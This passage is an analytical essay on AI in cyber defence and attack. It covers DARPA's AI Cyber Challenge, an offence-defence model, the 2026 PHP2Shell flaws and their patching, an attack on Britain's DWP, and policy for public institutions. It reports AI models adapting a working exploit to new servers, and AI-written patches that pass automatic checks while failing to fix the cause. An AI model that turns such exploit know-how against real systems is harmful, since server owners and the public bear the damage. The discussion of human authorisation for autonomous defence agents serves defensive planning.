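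*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the code of all seven systems and found that they worked in broadly similar ways. They all used fuzzing to find flaws, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing takes few resources, but random changes rarely produce anything as structured as a valid spreadsheet, so a fuzzer may never reach a flaw in the code that reads spreadsheets. Language models helped by reading the code and writing short scripts that produced inputs in the right format. In most systems a model also picked out suspicious pieces of code and tried to construct an input that would make each one fail.

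An entry then had to prove the flaw was real by submitting an input that reliably triggered it. A model can write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist, but the organisers could check a crash by running the program on that input.

To write a patch, a model looked for the cause of the crash and drafted a change to the code. The system rebuilt the program, fed it the crashing input again and usually ran the program's ordinary tests. If something failed, the model tried again using the error messages. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Teams earned less for late answers and lost points for inaccurate ones.

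DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws, which would mean the systems found 77 per cent and patched 61 per cent. It later corrected the total to 63, so official pages now give 86 and 68 per cent. The 68 per cent is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA in one place describes it as a share of the flaws that teams identified. The teams patched 80 per cent of the flaws they identified.

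In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. In the final they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. That figure apparently covers only running the systems, not the two years it took to build them or the $8.5 million DARPA paid the top three teams.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12.

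### What the contest did not test

Researchers at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, co-wrote the paper, but many of its findings are unflattering to the contest. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs under laboratory conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so finding about half of them did not require AI. But the teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, including 14 in Java programs, where the fuzzer found only four. The paper credits most of this improvement to language models.

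The outcome of the contest depended as much on reliability as on skill. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and the winner built most of its lead after that. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that used only the basic techniques but never broke down would have finished in the top three.

Many patches were also wrong in ways that automatic tests did not catch. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the planted flaws along with proof of each one. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches from one agent that passed every automatic check, and 26 of 57 from the other. One patch stopped a program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges of images. Others cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause. The contest entries mostly did better than these agents. About 84 per cent of the winner's patches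 were correct, but only 23 per cent of one finalist's were.

The AI agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But the agents produced the patches for a few hundred dollars, and the reviewers then needed two working weeks to check them. If human review stays this slow, it will limit how quickly anyone can safely use AI repairs.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. These flaws are better evidence than the contest results because nobody designed them for a machine to find.

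The companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success working with the US health department to find and fix flaws in medical devices. But it had to build a new system because the devices contain only machine code, while the contest had provided readable source code.

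### Have commercial models overtaken the entries?

The contest entries had not found as wide a range of zero-days as Anthropic announced for Claude Mythos in April 2026. Some finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools are similarly effective and much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and learn very little. But at least one finalist, Theori, sells its system and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, and Cybersecurity Dive does not describe a test of Mythos and the finalists' tools on the same code.

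The comparison is also a little artificial because the entries themselves depended on commercial models, paid for with credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A team can replace last year's model with a better one and keep the rest of its system.

Commercial models are probably now better at finding flaws than the contest entries were in 2025. The parts of the entries that test patches may stay useful for longer. Hospitals and factories often run unusual equipment and cannot easily find out whether a patch will break it. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, says his conversations with such organisations are mostly about checking patches.

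### Does more searching help attackers or defenders?

Attackers can search for flaws with the same models as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the offence–defence balance changes even when both sides get better at searching. They expect growing effort on both sides to help attackers at first and defenders later.

A border wall roughly illustrates why. An invader can go around a wall that covers only half the border. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

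Their model for software starts with a program that contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the two sides search independently, the expected number is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
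|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When each side finds only 10 flaws, they will probably have just one in common, so the defender's work barely reduces the number the attacker can exploit. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used this kind of reasoning in 2005 to question whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. In this model, he is right when effort is low. But once both sides find more than half the flaws, further progress by both leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit.

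Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge making simplifying assumptions, including that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. In the extreme case, both find the same 50 flaws and the attacker has none left to use, instead of 25. Two PHP flaws that developers patched in October 2026 provide some evidence of overlap. OpenAI and the security company Calif reported the same underlying problem on the same day in August, and another company, Wiz, reported a way to attack it 13 days later. This is only one case, and attackers who use different models may find different flaws.

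The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that in the long run, defenders win only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Less than a month after its emergency patches, PHP released a version that fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Those fixes might mean that defenders are clearing an old backlog, or that they have barely started. Nobody can tell which row of the table PHP is in, because *N* is unknown.

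The argument also assumes that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, but the remaining flaws are usually harder to find. In that case, the attacker's advantage still rises and falls, but it never quite reaches zero because neither side finds every flaw.

The table also assumes equal effort by attackers and defenders. Defenders may currently have an advantage here, because AI companies give vetted security researchers access to their strongest models and watch for misuse by others. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve.

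The model's most important assumption is that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, somebody still has to write a patch, and thousands or millions of other people have to install it.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

After someone reports a flaw, the program's maintainers have to check the report, agree on a fix, then write and test it. They may then share the patch privately with companies that distribute the program, so that everyone can release it at the same time. Each organisation that uses the program then has to find out that it does, test the new version and restart its computers. AI has sped up finding flaws and writing patches far more than the later steps.

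Suppose that attackers learn of a flaw on the same day as its developers. The developers take *R* days to release a patch, and after that, half of the computers that are still vulnerable install it every *H* days. A computer is then exposed for an average of

*R* + *H* / ln 2 ≈ *R* + 1.44*H* days.

| Time to release a patch | Time for half the remaining computers to install it | Average exposure |
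|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 53 days |
| 45 minutes | 30 days | 43 days |
| 10 days | 15 days | 32 days |
| 10 days | 1 day | 11 days |

Cutting the repair time from ten days to the contest's 45 minutes shortens the exposure by less than a fifth, while installing patches twice as fast shortens it by two-fifths. Thirty days is not a pessimistic figure. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that 29 days after PHP released its October patches, more than half of about 50 million exposed servers had not installed them.

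If attackers learn of a flaw only when the patch comes out, the repair time does not affect how long systems are exposed. Exposure begins when the patch is released, because attackers can use AI to study it. A faster repair makes that exposure begin sooner, although it also leaves attackers less time to find the flaw on their own.

Slow installation also makes the attackers' speed matter less. At the 30-day rate, an attacker who takes a week to turn a patch into an exploit can still use it against 85 per cent of the original targets, and one who takes a day can use it against 98 per cent. If half the remaining computers installed the patch every day, those shares would fall to less than 1 per cent and 50 per cent respectively. Faster attacks therefore increase the risk more for organisations that patch within a few days than for those that take months.

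Companies can install patches quickly. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* describes how Webglobe, a web hosting company, patched the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. The oldest versions took until the next day because no patch existed and Webglobe's staff had to write one. Webglobe reported these times itself, but they suggest that a well-organised firm can finish in hours the patching that others have not finished in a month.

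Organisations do not have to rush every patch. Attackers used less than 1 per cent of known vulnerabilities in 2025, according to research by the company VulnCheck, summarised in TechTarget's *News brief*. A small team could sensibly concentrate on those few, at least while writing an exploit took skill and time. AI reduces the skill and time needed, so attackers may start using flaws that used to be too much trouble.

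Even perfect patching would not stop most attacks. IBM found that attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 40 per cent of the incidents it saw in 2025, as TechRadar's *Hackers are harnessing AI to exploit security flaws faster than ever* reports. Many other intruders log in with stolen passwords, which patching would not prevent.

### Why attackers can automate more freely

Defenders mostly cannot yet hand the installation of fixes to AI as well, even if it is the slow step. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports why, as explained in September 2026 by Dave Chismon, the chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC. He begins with the researcher Halvar Flake's saying that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

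An attacker's AI can tell whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or fails. It can therefore keep trying without human help, and it loses little when an attempt fails. A defender often gets no such signal. If nobody breaks in this month, a new firewall rule may have worked, or perhaps nobody tried. Defenders also have to change the systems they are protecting, so a bad patch can shut down the company just as an attack can. Chismon noted that a board "can't shout at an attacker over the phone", but somebody has to answer for an outage caused by a patch.

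His argument is strong for changes to live systems but weaker for finding and fixing flaws in code before anyone installs it. In DARPA's contest, defenders had a clear test of whether a repair worked, because they could check if the input that had crashed the program still did. A mistake on a test copy also harms nobody. The test could miss errors, such as the wrong colours in the repaired image program, but it was good enough for the systems to work for days on their own.

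Chismon suggested that defenders start by using AI for low-risk tasks, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and judge each further step partly by how far its effects would spread and whether people could reverse them. This resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which the NCSC helped to write, is more hopeful and lists stronger systems and better threat detection as possible benefits. The two views are compatible if AI helps attackers before it helps defenders.

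When Chismon wrote, the evidence did not yet show attackers gaining an advantage. Software makers had released patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders had apparently used the new models first. Attackers may also have begun to use them without the results being visible yet, since intruders can stay hidden for months.

By the end of November, there was evidence of a sharp rise in breaches. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to cyber attacks, make technology or sell insurance for *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most reported far more breaches in October, and many reported increases of 30 to 100 per cent compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. Cisco's incidents were more than double its average for the year. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many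 victims in one day as it had from January to June.

Not every firm saw an increase. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as in the previous October. Rapid7's total rose by 41 per cent, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Some of the other figures count requests for help, which would also rise if worried customers asked for checks after reading about the PHP flaws. These companies sell protection, so they benefit from alarm, though a firm that is turning customers away has little need to attract more. Attacks very probably did increase in October, but it is harder to say how much of the increase was due to AI, because the firms mostly counted break-ins rather than identifying the tools attackers used.

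### The PHP flaws

PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites whose programming language is known. The more important of its two flaws occurs when PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data. PHP then jumps straight to its clean-up routine, which treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker who triggers this at the right moment may be able to run commands on the server without a password. The faulty code dates back to at least 2012.

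People had seen signs of the problem before AI found a way to exploit it. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's code on commission from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While working on the audit's findings, a PHP developer noticed that running out of memory could cause trouble. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that the team knew of no way to exploit this at the time and gave priority to clearer problems. Each possible fix also had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the team could not agree on one.

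The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, has called this a structural failure. It has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). A public body had paid for the audit, but the audit was of limited use without enough people to fix the problems it found.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif showed that the flaw allowed an attacker to take control of a server. He had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, though ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a consultant who says a human decided where to look. The repair then became PHP's top priority, but it still took 71 days to release. The team used AI to check reports and confirm that exploits worked, while people made every decision and worked on every patch. They also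 handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. DARPA's 45-minute average is a poor guide to how long it takes to repair a flaw this deep in a program that millions of websites depend on.

The PHP team planned to publish the patches on 22 October, but moved the release to the 21st after the two flaws' identification numbers appeared on public forums on the afternoon of the 20th. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which takes its title from the flaws' nickname, reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working that evening. The next morning, the software company Chainguard released patched copies of PHP more than six hours before the PHP team did, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it. By the official release, according to Fastly, more than 100 internet addresses had used scanning tools named after the flaws.

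Governments reacted quickly. Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take their systems offline if they could not patch them. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services did so, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice. Japan's prime minister posted a warning.

But nobody reported mass exploitation in October. Within days security companies had counted millions of suspicious requests, but many of these only checked whether a server was vulnerable. About a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded came from tools that identified themselves as defensive. The first confirmed successful attacks, on 24 October, were against decoy servers that researchers had set up. Amazon later found that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. It does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws.

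Victims soon emerged, though only a few. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that on 26 October the company Dream described a campaign that had taken over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The control page on these firewalls runs on PHP. Two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that the intruder recovered a stored password there and then tried passwords against every user account on the network. A patch would not have undone that theft. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) reports that Palo Alto's researchers withdrew an earlier claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government body.

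About three weeks after the patches, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought others had exaggerated the danger. More cases may emerge, because victims often discover a break-in weeks or months later. Fast patching by large hosting companies and taking some sites offline must have helped. But with tens of millions of servers still open to attack, these measures cannot fully explain why so few attacks succeeded.

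A better explanation is that the flaws are hard to exploit. An exploit that works on one server usually fails on the next, because it depends on exactly how each server arranges its memory. In Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five AI models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to another server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three, all open-weight models, failed, including one that tried for more than 20 hours. The test covered only one target, but it suggests why criminals, who find it harder to use the best commercial models freely, did not break into millions of servers.

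GPT-5.6 Sol was helping researchers exploit these flaws in August. If open-weight models trail the frontier by the four to six months that Haigh cites, an open-weight model may be able to adapt the exploit between December 2026 and February 2027. Even if half of the unpatched servers installed the patch every 30 days, a faster rate than in the first month, about 6 million of the original 50 million would still be vulnerable in late January.

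## What must public institutions do to withstand AI-enabled cyber attacks?

To withstand cyber attacks, a public institution must first know what systems it has. Some of the servers that still lack the PHP patches presumably belong to organisations that do not know they run PHP. The institution must also limit what attackers can reach from the internet, patch flaws, detect intruders, isolate the computers they enter, keep essential services running and restore the rest.

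The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) recommends much the same measures and acknowledges that they are more urgent rather than new. The agency heads who signed it in June urged boards and chief executives to give security staff authority and money, and to assume that some attacks will succeed.

The NCSC's annual review supports this focus on basics. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It had to help with 337 of them and judged 80 to be nationally significant. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began by one of four routes, against which defences have existed for years: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a weakness in a remote service.

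The fall from 204 nationally significant incidents to 80 a year later is poor evidence that Britain has become safer, because the NCSC may have changed how it counts. The Straits Times' *UK must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* reports that in April 2026 Richard Horne put the rate at about four a week. At that rate, the NCSC would have reached 80 in January, less than halfway through its reporting year.

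### Who has to do what

The organisation that owns the computers has to do most of the work of defending them. National agencies can warn, advise and sometimes give orders, but they rarely run the systems.

| Function | Who has to do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Know what exists | Each organisation, with outside scans by a national agency | A named owner for every system |
| Reduce exposure | The system's owner | Authority to disconnect a service that people find convenient |
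| Patch | Each organisation; CISA sets deadlines for US civilian agencies | Engineers, a test copy and permission to interrupt the service |
| Detect | The organisation's security team, with warnings from national agencies | Complete logs and people to read them at night |
| Isolate | Whoever is on duty | Permission, given in advance, to shut systems down |
| Keep services running | The head of the service | Spare staff and a way to work without the main computers |
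| Recover | The system's owner, with national help after serious attacks | Tested backups and forensic specialists |

### Knowing what exists and what attackers can reach

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits, shows how hard it can be to keep a list of systems. Tech Monitor's *DWP to automate antiquated threat detection system that relies on Excel spreadsheets* describes a 2023 contract notice in which the department admitted that several teams were tracking vulnerabilities with spreadsheets and emails. Staff spent a lot of time working out which flaws affected which systems, and the department was looking for a supplier to automate this.

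Equipment can also go unpatched because nobody thinks they are responsible for it. In *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026), the security specialist Jacob Krell cites a British government-commissioned study of the routers and switches that connect office computers to industrial machinery. The study found that the office team and the machinery team each left the patching to the other. Schelling had found that military surprises also arise when people leave a task to someone else.

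A national agency can find some forgotten computers by scanning the internet. The NCSC's free Early Warning service warned 8,500 organisations last year that intruders might have got into their systems. The government has put £70 million into a new centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. But outside scans cannot find everything inside a hospital's network, so the hospital still needs its own list of computers.

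Disconnecting a system that does not need the internet is usually cheaper than defending it, and it works even against flaws nobody has discovered. Peter Haigh of the NCSC put this near the top of his December advice, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He told organisations to put other systems behind an identity check or a private company network. He also recommended passkeys, which replace a password with a secret key stored on the user's phone or computer, so phishers have no password to steal.

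Public services can only partly follow this advice. A company can keep its accounting software off the public internet, but a benefits office needs a website that millions of people can use from home.

### Patching in three days or within hours

The United States has the clearest legal deadlines for patches. In June 2026 CISA issued a binding directive to federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of each patch by four questions:

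- Can people reach the computer from the public internet?
- Has anyone already used the flaw in an attack?
- Can an attacker automate every step of using it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered vulnerability, so an agency only has to work out which of its computers are exposed. The most dangerous combinations of answers carry a three-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Agencies must also check those computers for signs of a break-in, because a patch does not remove an intruder already inside. Agencies can leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade.

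Attackers use so few of the known security flaws that prioritizing flaws by risk frees staff to work on the dangerous ones. But AI may let attackers automate a step that used to need a skilled person. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then has to notice and revise its assessment of whether the attack can be automated before attackers exploit the flaw.

CISA's three-day deadline may also be too long. Haigh told British organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". If attackers need one day to turn a patch into an exploit, an agency that takes all three days to install it is exposed for two. To move faster without breaking its payment system, the agency needs a test copy of the system, engineers who work at weekends and a manager who will accept a short interruption.

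The directive covers only a small part of the systems the public relies on. It exempts national security systems, and CISA cannot give such orders to states, cities or private companies because its "authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," as CISA official Butera told AFCEA. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the directive does not directly bind federal contractors either, although agencies have to review their contracts.

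FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires the companies that sell them to adopt matching rules by 7 December. Enforcement against the agencies themselves is less certain. CISA's previous patching directive required them to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty.

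### Detecting and isolating an intruder

An intruder who controls a computer can often delete the records of what happened on it. CISA therefore advised organisations in its November alert to collect their logs on a separate, protected system, as MeriTalk reports. It also told them to look for sudden bursts of activity, security tools that have stopped working and unusual traffic leaving the network.

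Public institutions may have very little time to respond to an attack. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after first infecting a computer. Elastic sells detection software, so it has an interest in making attacks look fast, but even an hour would be too short for many public bodies. Suppose an analyst notices the intrusion after five minutes, spends ten minutes checking it and then needs half an hour to reach a director who can approve a shutdown. The intruder has had 45 minutes, most of which the analyst spent trying to reach the director.

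CISA recommends naming in advance the people who are authorized to contain an attack. This costs almost nothing, but leaders have to accept that a junior employee will sometimes shut down a service overnight because of a false alarm.

Isolation also depends on the network's design. If engineers have divided it into separate parts, staff can disconnect one and leave the others running. Otherwise, staff may have to switch everything off.

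### The attack on Britain's pensions department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected suspicious activity on Thursday 26 November 2026 and took its websites for pensions, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and disability payments offline at 9 p.m. *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that two days later the DWP confirmed a deliberate attack, which it called "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". Cybernews' *UK government’s benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reports that officials ruled out ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and said that nobody had moved any money.

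The government has not named the attackers or said how far they got. It has found no evidence that they took personal data, but investigators are still checking. A week is not long to work out what hackers took. When hackers attacked Britain's Legal Aid Agency in 2025, officials noticed on 23 April but did not realise until mid-May how much the hackers had taken.

Whether the attackers used AI is also less certain than the headlines suggest. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee, "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack." LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes his reason as "the speed and nature of the activity". Speed alone proves little, because attackers have long used ordinary programs that try thousands of passwords or web addresses a minute. The nature of the activity could be better evidence, for instance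 if the attackers' software changed its approach sensibly after each failure, but the government has not published any details. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly cautions that this is an official assessment and not a finished forensic finding. AI was probably involved, since ministers have seen unpublished evidence, but nobody outside government can check it.

The department did well at keeping its most important service running. It continued to pay existing pensions and benefits, put 600 extra staff on its telephone lines and promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. Officials said they had rehearsed for such an event.

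Stavrou and Martin report in *DWP confirms cyber attack forced pension and benefits systems offline* that payments continued, but the 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not use their online accounts. Nobody could make a new claim for Universal Credit or disability payments on the Friday, so the continued payments did not help people who had just lost their jobs. A plan for keeping services running has to cover people who have not yet claimed, perhaps with a paper form and an emergency payment.

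The department restored its services in stages. Universal Credit came back early the next week, and state pension and child maintenance accounts followed by 4 December. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the department warned of intermittent access. Restoring everything at once would have been quicker for the public but might have let the attackers back in.

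### Why old systems are the hard case

ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* quotes Trevor Dearing of Illumio, a security company that sells software for dividing up networks. He said that public networks are full of old systems, and that an organisation has to "pull the plug" if it cannot tell how far an intruder has moved. The suggestion that the attackers got into the DWP through an old system comes from these general remarks, and nobody has shown that it is true.

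The British government's Cyber Action Plan, published in January 2026, estimated that old systems make up about 28 per cent of the government's technology, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A year earlier, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that departments lacked fully funded repair plans for about half of the most vulnerable of these systems.

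Old systems make almost all of the seven functions harder. The people who built them may have retired without documenting them properly. The manufacturer may no longer write patches, and the computers may be too old to run modern detection software or check identities with a passkey. Other services often depend on these systems, so switching one off can stop several more. Their obscurity used to give some protection because few hackers bothered to learn an outdated programming language, but AI models that can read old code may remove that protection.

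The Legal Aid Agency is a better documented example than the DWP. Intruders took the agency's personal data about people who had applied for legal aid since 2010, including criminal records. The Independent's *Solicitors criticise ‘antiquated’ Legal Aid Agency IT system after cyber attack* quotes a Ministry of Justice source who said officials had known about the system's vulnerabilities for years. The source blamed the previous government, so the remark was partly political. The ministry was weeks away from introducing a replacement when it discovered the attack.

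Old systems also slow recovery. After criminals attacked the British Library in October 2023, the library still had safe copies of its digital collections. But it could not simply reinstall much of its old software, because the makers no longer supported it or it would not run on the new, more secure computers. During the emergency, the library had to replace systems it could have replaced earlier at its own pace. Testing backups therefore has to include checking that the software will run on a new machine.

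Haigh advises taking any system offline if staff cannot scan, patch or monitor it. The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities". The advice is sound for a forgotten web server, but an old system may be the only one that can calculate pensions. The usual compromise is to keep such a system running behind newer equipment, let only a few computers connect to it and monitor those connections closely. This reduces the danger while the department pays for a replacement, which may take years.

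AI can help public institutions find flaws in their software. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used frontier models to search government code and found hundreds of possible flaws. But an audit helped PHP very little when its developers lacked the people to act on the findings, and departments with old software are likely to have the same problem.

### Defence that acts on its own

Britain's Cyber Shield is a five-year programme to build automated defences against fast attacks for the whole country. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the plan in July 2026. "Red" AI agents would search an organisation's systems for weaknesses, as hired hackers do now, and "blue" agents would defend them. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agents would work under the control of the organisations that own the systems.

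Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists the plan's six parts: trustworthy agents, a secure way for agents in different organisations to cooperate, automated discovery and repair of flaws, shared warnings, national scanning, and rapid countermeasures such as blocking a malicious web address for everyone. Some national scanning already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC accepts that parts of the plan need significant research.

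The government has committed £60 million to the first phase. According to techUK, the NCSC will provide the platform and intelligence, while companies and open-source developers build and run the agents. This division of labour uses knowledge the NCSC lacks, but a hospital will have to judge the quality of agents it did not build. The GAO found that no widely accepted criteria exist for measuring how well generative AI defends a network.

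Several security specialists doubt that Cyber Shield deals with the most urgent problem. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse told Computer Weekly that most break-ins result from weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. Krell asked how autonomous repair could work on networks whose owners can't manage ordinary patches. They are right about the next year or two. But even organisations with good basic security will need some automatic defence if attackers move within minutes, and the NCSC has to start researching automatic defence before it needs the results.

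Automatic defence can also cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The failure involved neither an attacker nor autonomous decisions by the software.

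An AI agent that can disconnect computers may do so by mistake. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout is especially worried about this risk in hospitals and factories, Professional Security reports. If many organisations use the same agent, it may make the same mistake in all of them at once. An attacker could also trigger the mistake by imitating an intrusion until the agent shuts down the service.

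The size of this risk depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The rule for warnings also applies here. An agent should act alone if the probability of a real attack is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose disconnecting an office laptop costs £200 in lost work, and waiting for a person to approve it would add £100,000 to the damage from a real attack. The agent should act if the chance of an attack is above 0.2 per cent. If disconnecting a hospital's patient records would cost £1 million and prevent £2 million of damage, it should act only if the chance is above 50 per cent. Few agents can estimate such chances reliably, so it makes sense to let them disconnect laptops but have a person decide whether to disconnect patient records.

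The GAO's list of 16 options for policymakers includes a similar division. Agencies could require a person to authorise any AI action with serious consequences. They could also keep a fallback, such as fixed rules or a manual procedure, for when the AI fails. They could also maintain their staff's existing skills, because without them a manual fallback would be of little use after a few years.

If an intruder can reach the patient records in eight minutes, this division works only when the person with authority is awake and reachable. Institutions that want humans to control the biggest decisions therefore also need enough staff to have someone with that authority available at all hours.

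### Staff and money

Staffing one monitoring desk day and night takes 168 hours a week. If each person works 37 hours, that requires more than four and a half people, or about six once holidays, training and illness are included. A national ministry can afford this, but a small town with an IT department of four cannot.

Councils can share a team, although sharing is risky. Four London councils suffered cyber attacks in November 2025, and Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025) notes that three of them shared an IT service. Westminster, one of the four, later admitted that the attackers had copied potentially sensitive data. A shared team is still better than none, but it should keep each council's network separate.

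American towns have lost some of their help with cyber defence. For two decades the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a non-profit service, sent threat warnings to state and local governments, largely with federal money. CISA stopped funding it in September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership. Large states can pay, but the smallest towns, which need the help most, are the most likely to drop out.

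CISA itself lost roughly a third of its about 3,400 employees during 2025, as staff accepted offers to resign, retired or moved to other work. The White House also asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by $495 million, about a sixth, arguing that CISA had strayed from its main job by working on disinformation. That would justify closing a few small programmes, but the departures went much further and included experienced people who had helped companies and local governments prepare for attacks. The agency's last Senate-confirmed director left in January 2025, and an acting director signed the Five Eyes statement 17 months later.

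CISA still issued its patching directive and responded to many AI-assisted attacks in 2026, so the cuts have not stopped its central work. They matter more if many organisations need help at once. ITPro reports CrowdStrike's finding that a Chinese-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. By comparison, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents in a year. No national agency, even CISA with its old staff numbers, could send people to every victim of a few such campaigns, so each organisation has to be able to manage the first days alone.

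Governments also struggle to hire. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three cyber security jobs in British government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Departments blamed low pay and slow recruitment. Temporary specialists usually cost more than permanent ones and take their knowledge of the systems with them when they leave.

Higher pay would help, but governments can be slow to arrange it. In 2014, Congress authorized the US Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to set special salaries for cyber specialists, but the department did not open the scheme until November 2021. AI may reduce the number of analysts an agency needs, since it can sort alerts much faster than people can. But the GAO's experts listed a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles, so the people agencies still need may be even harder to find.

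### Must the law make companies do it?

The main argument for mandatory standards is that private companies own much of the infrastructure the public depends on but do not bear all the losses when it fails. Horne similarly complained that Britain had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap".

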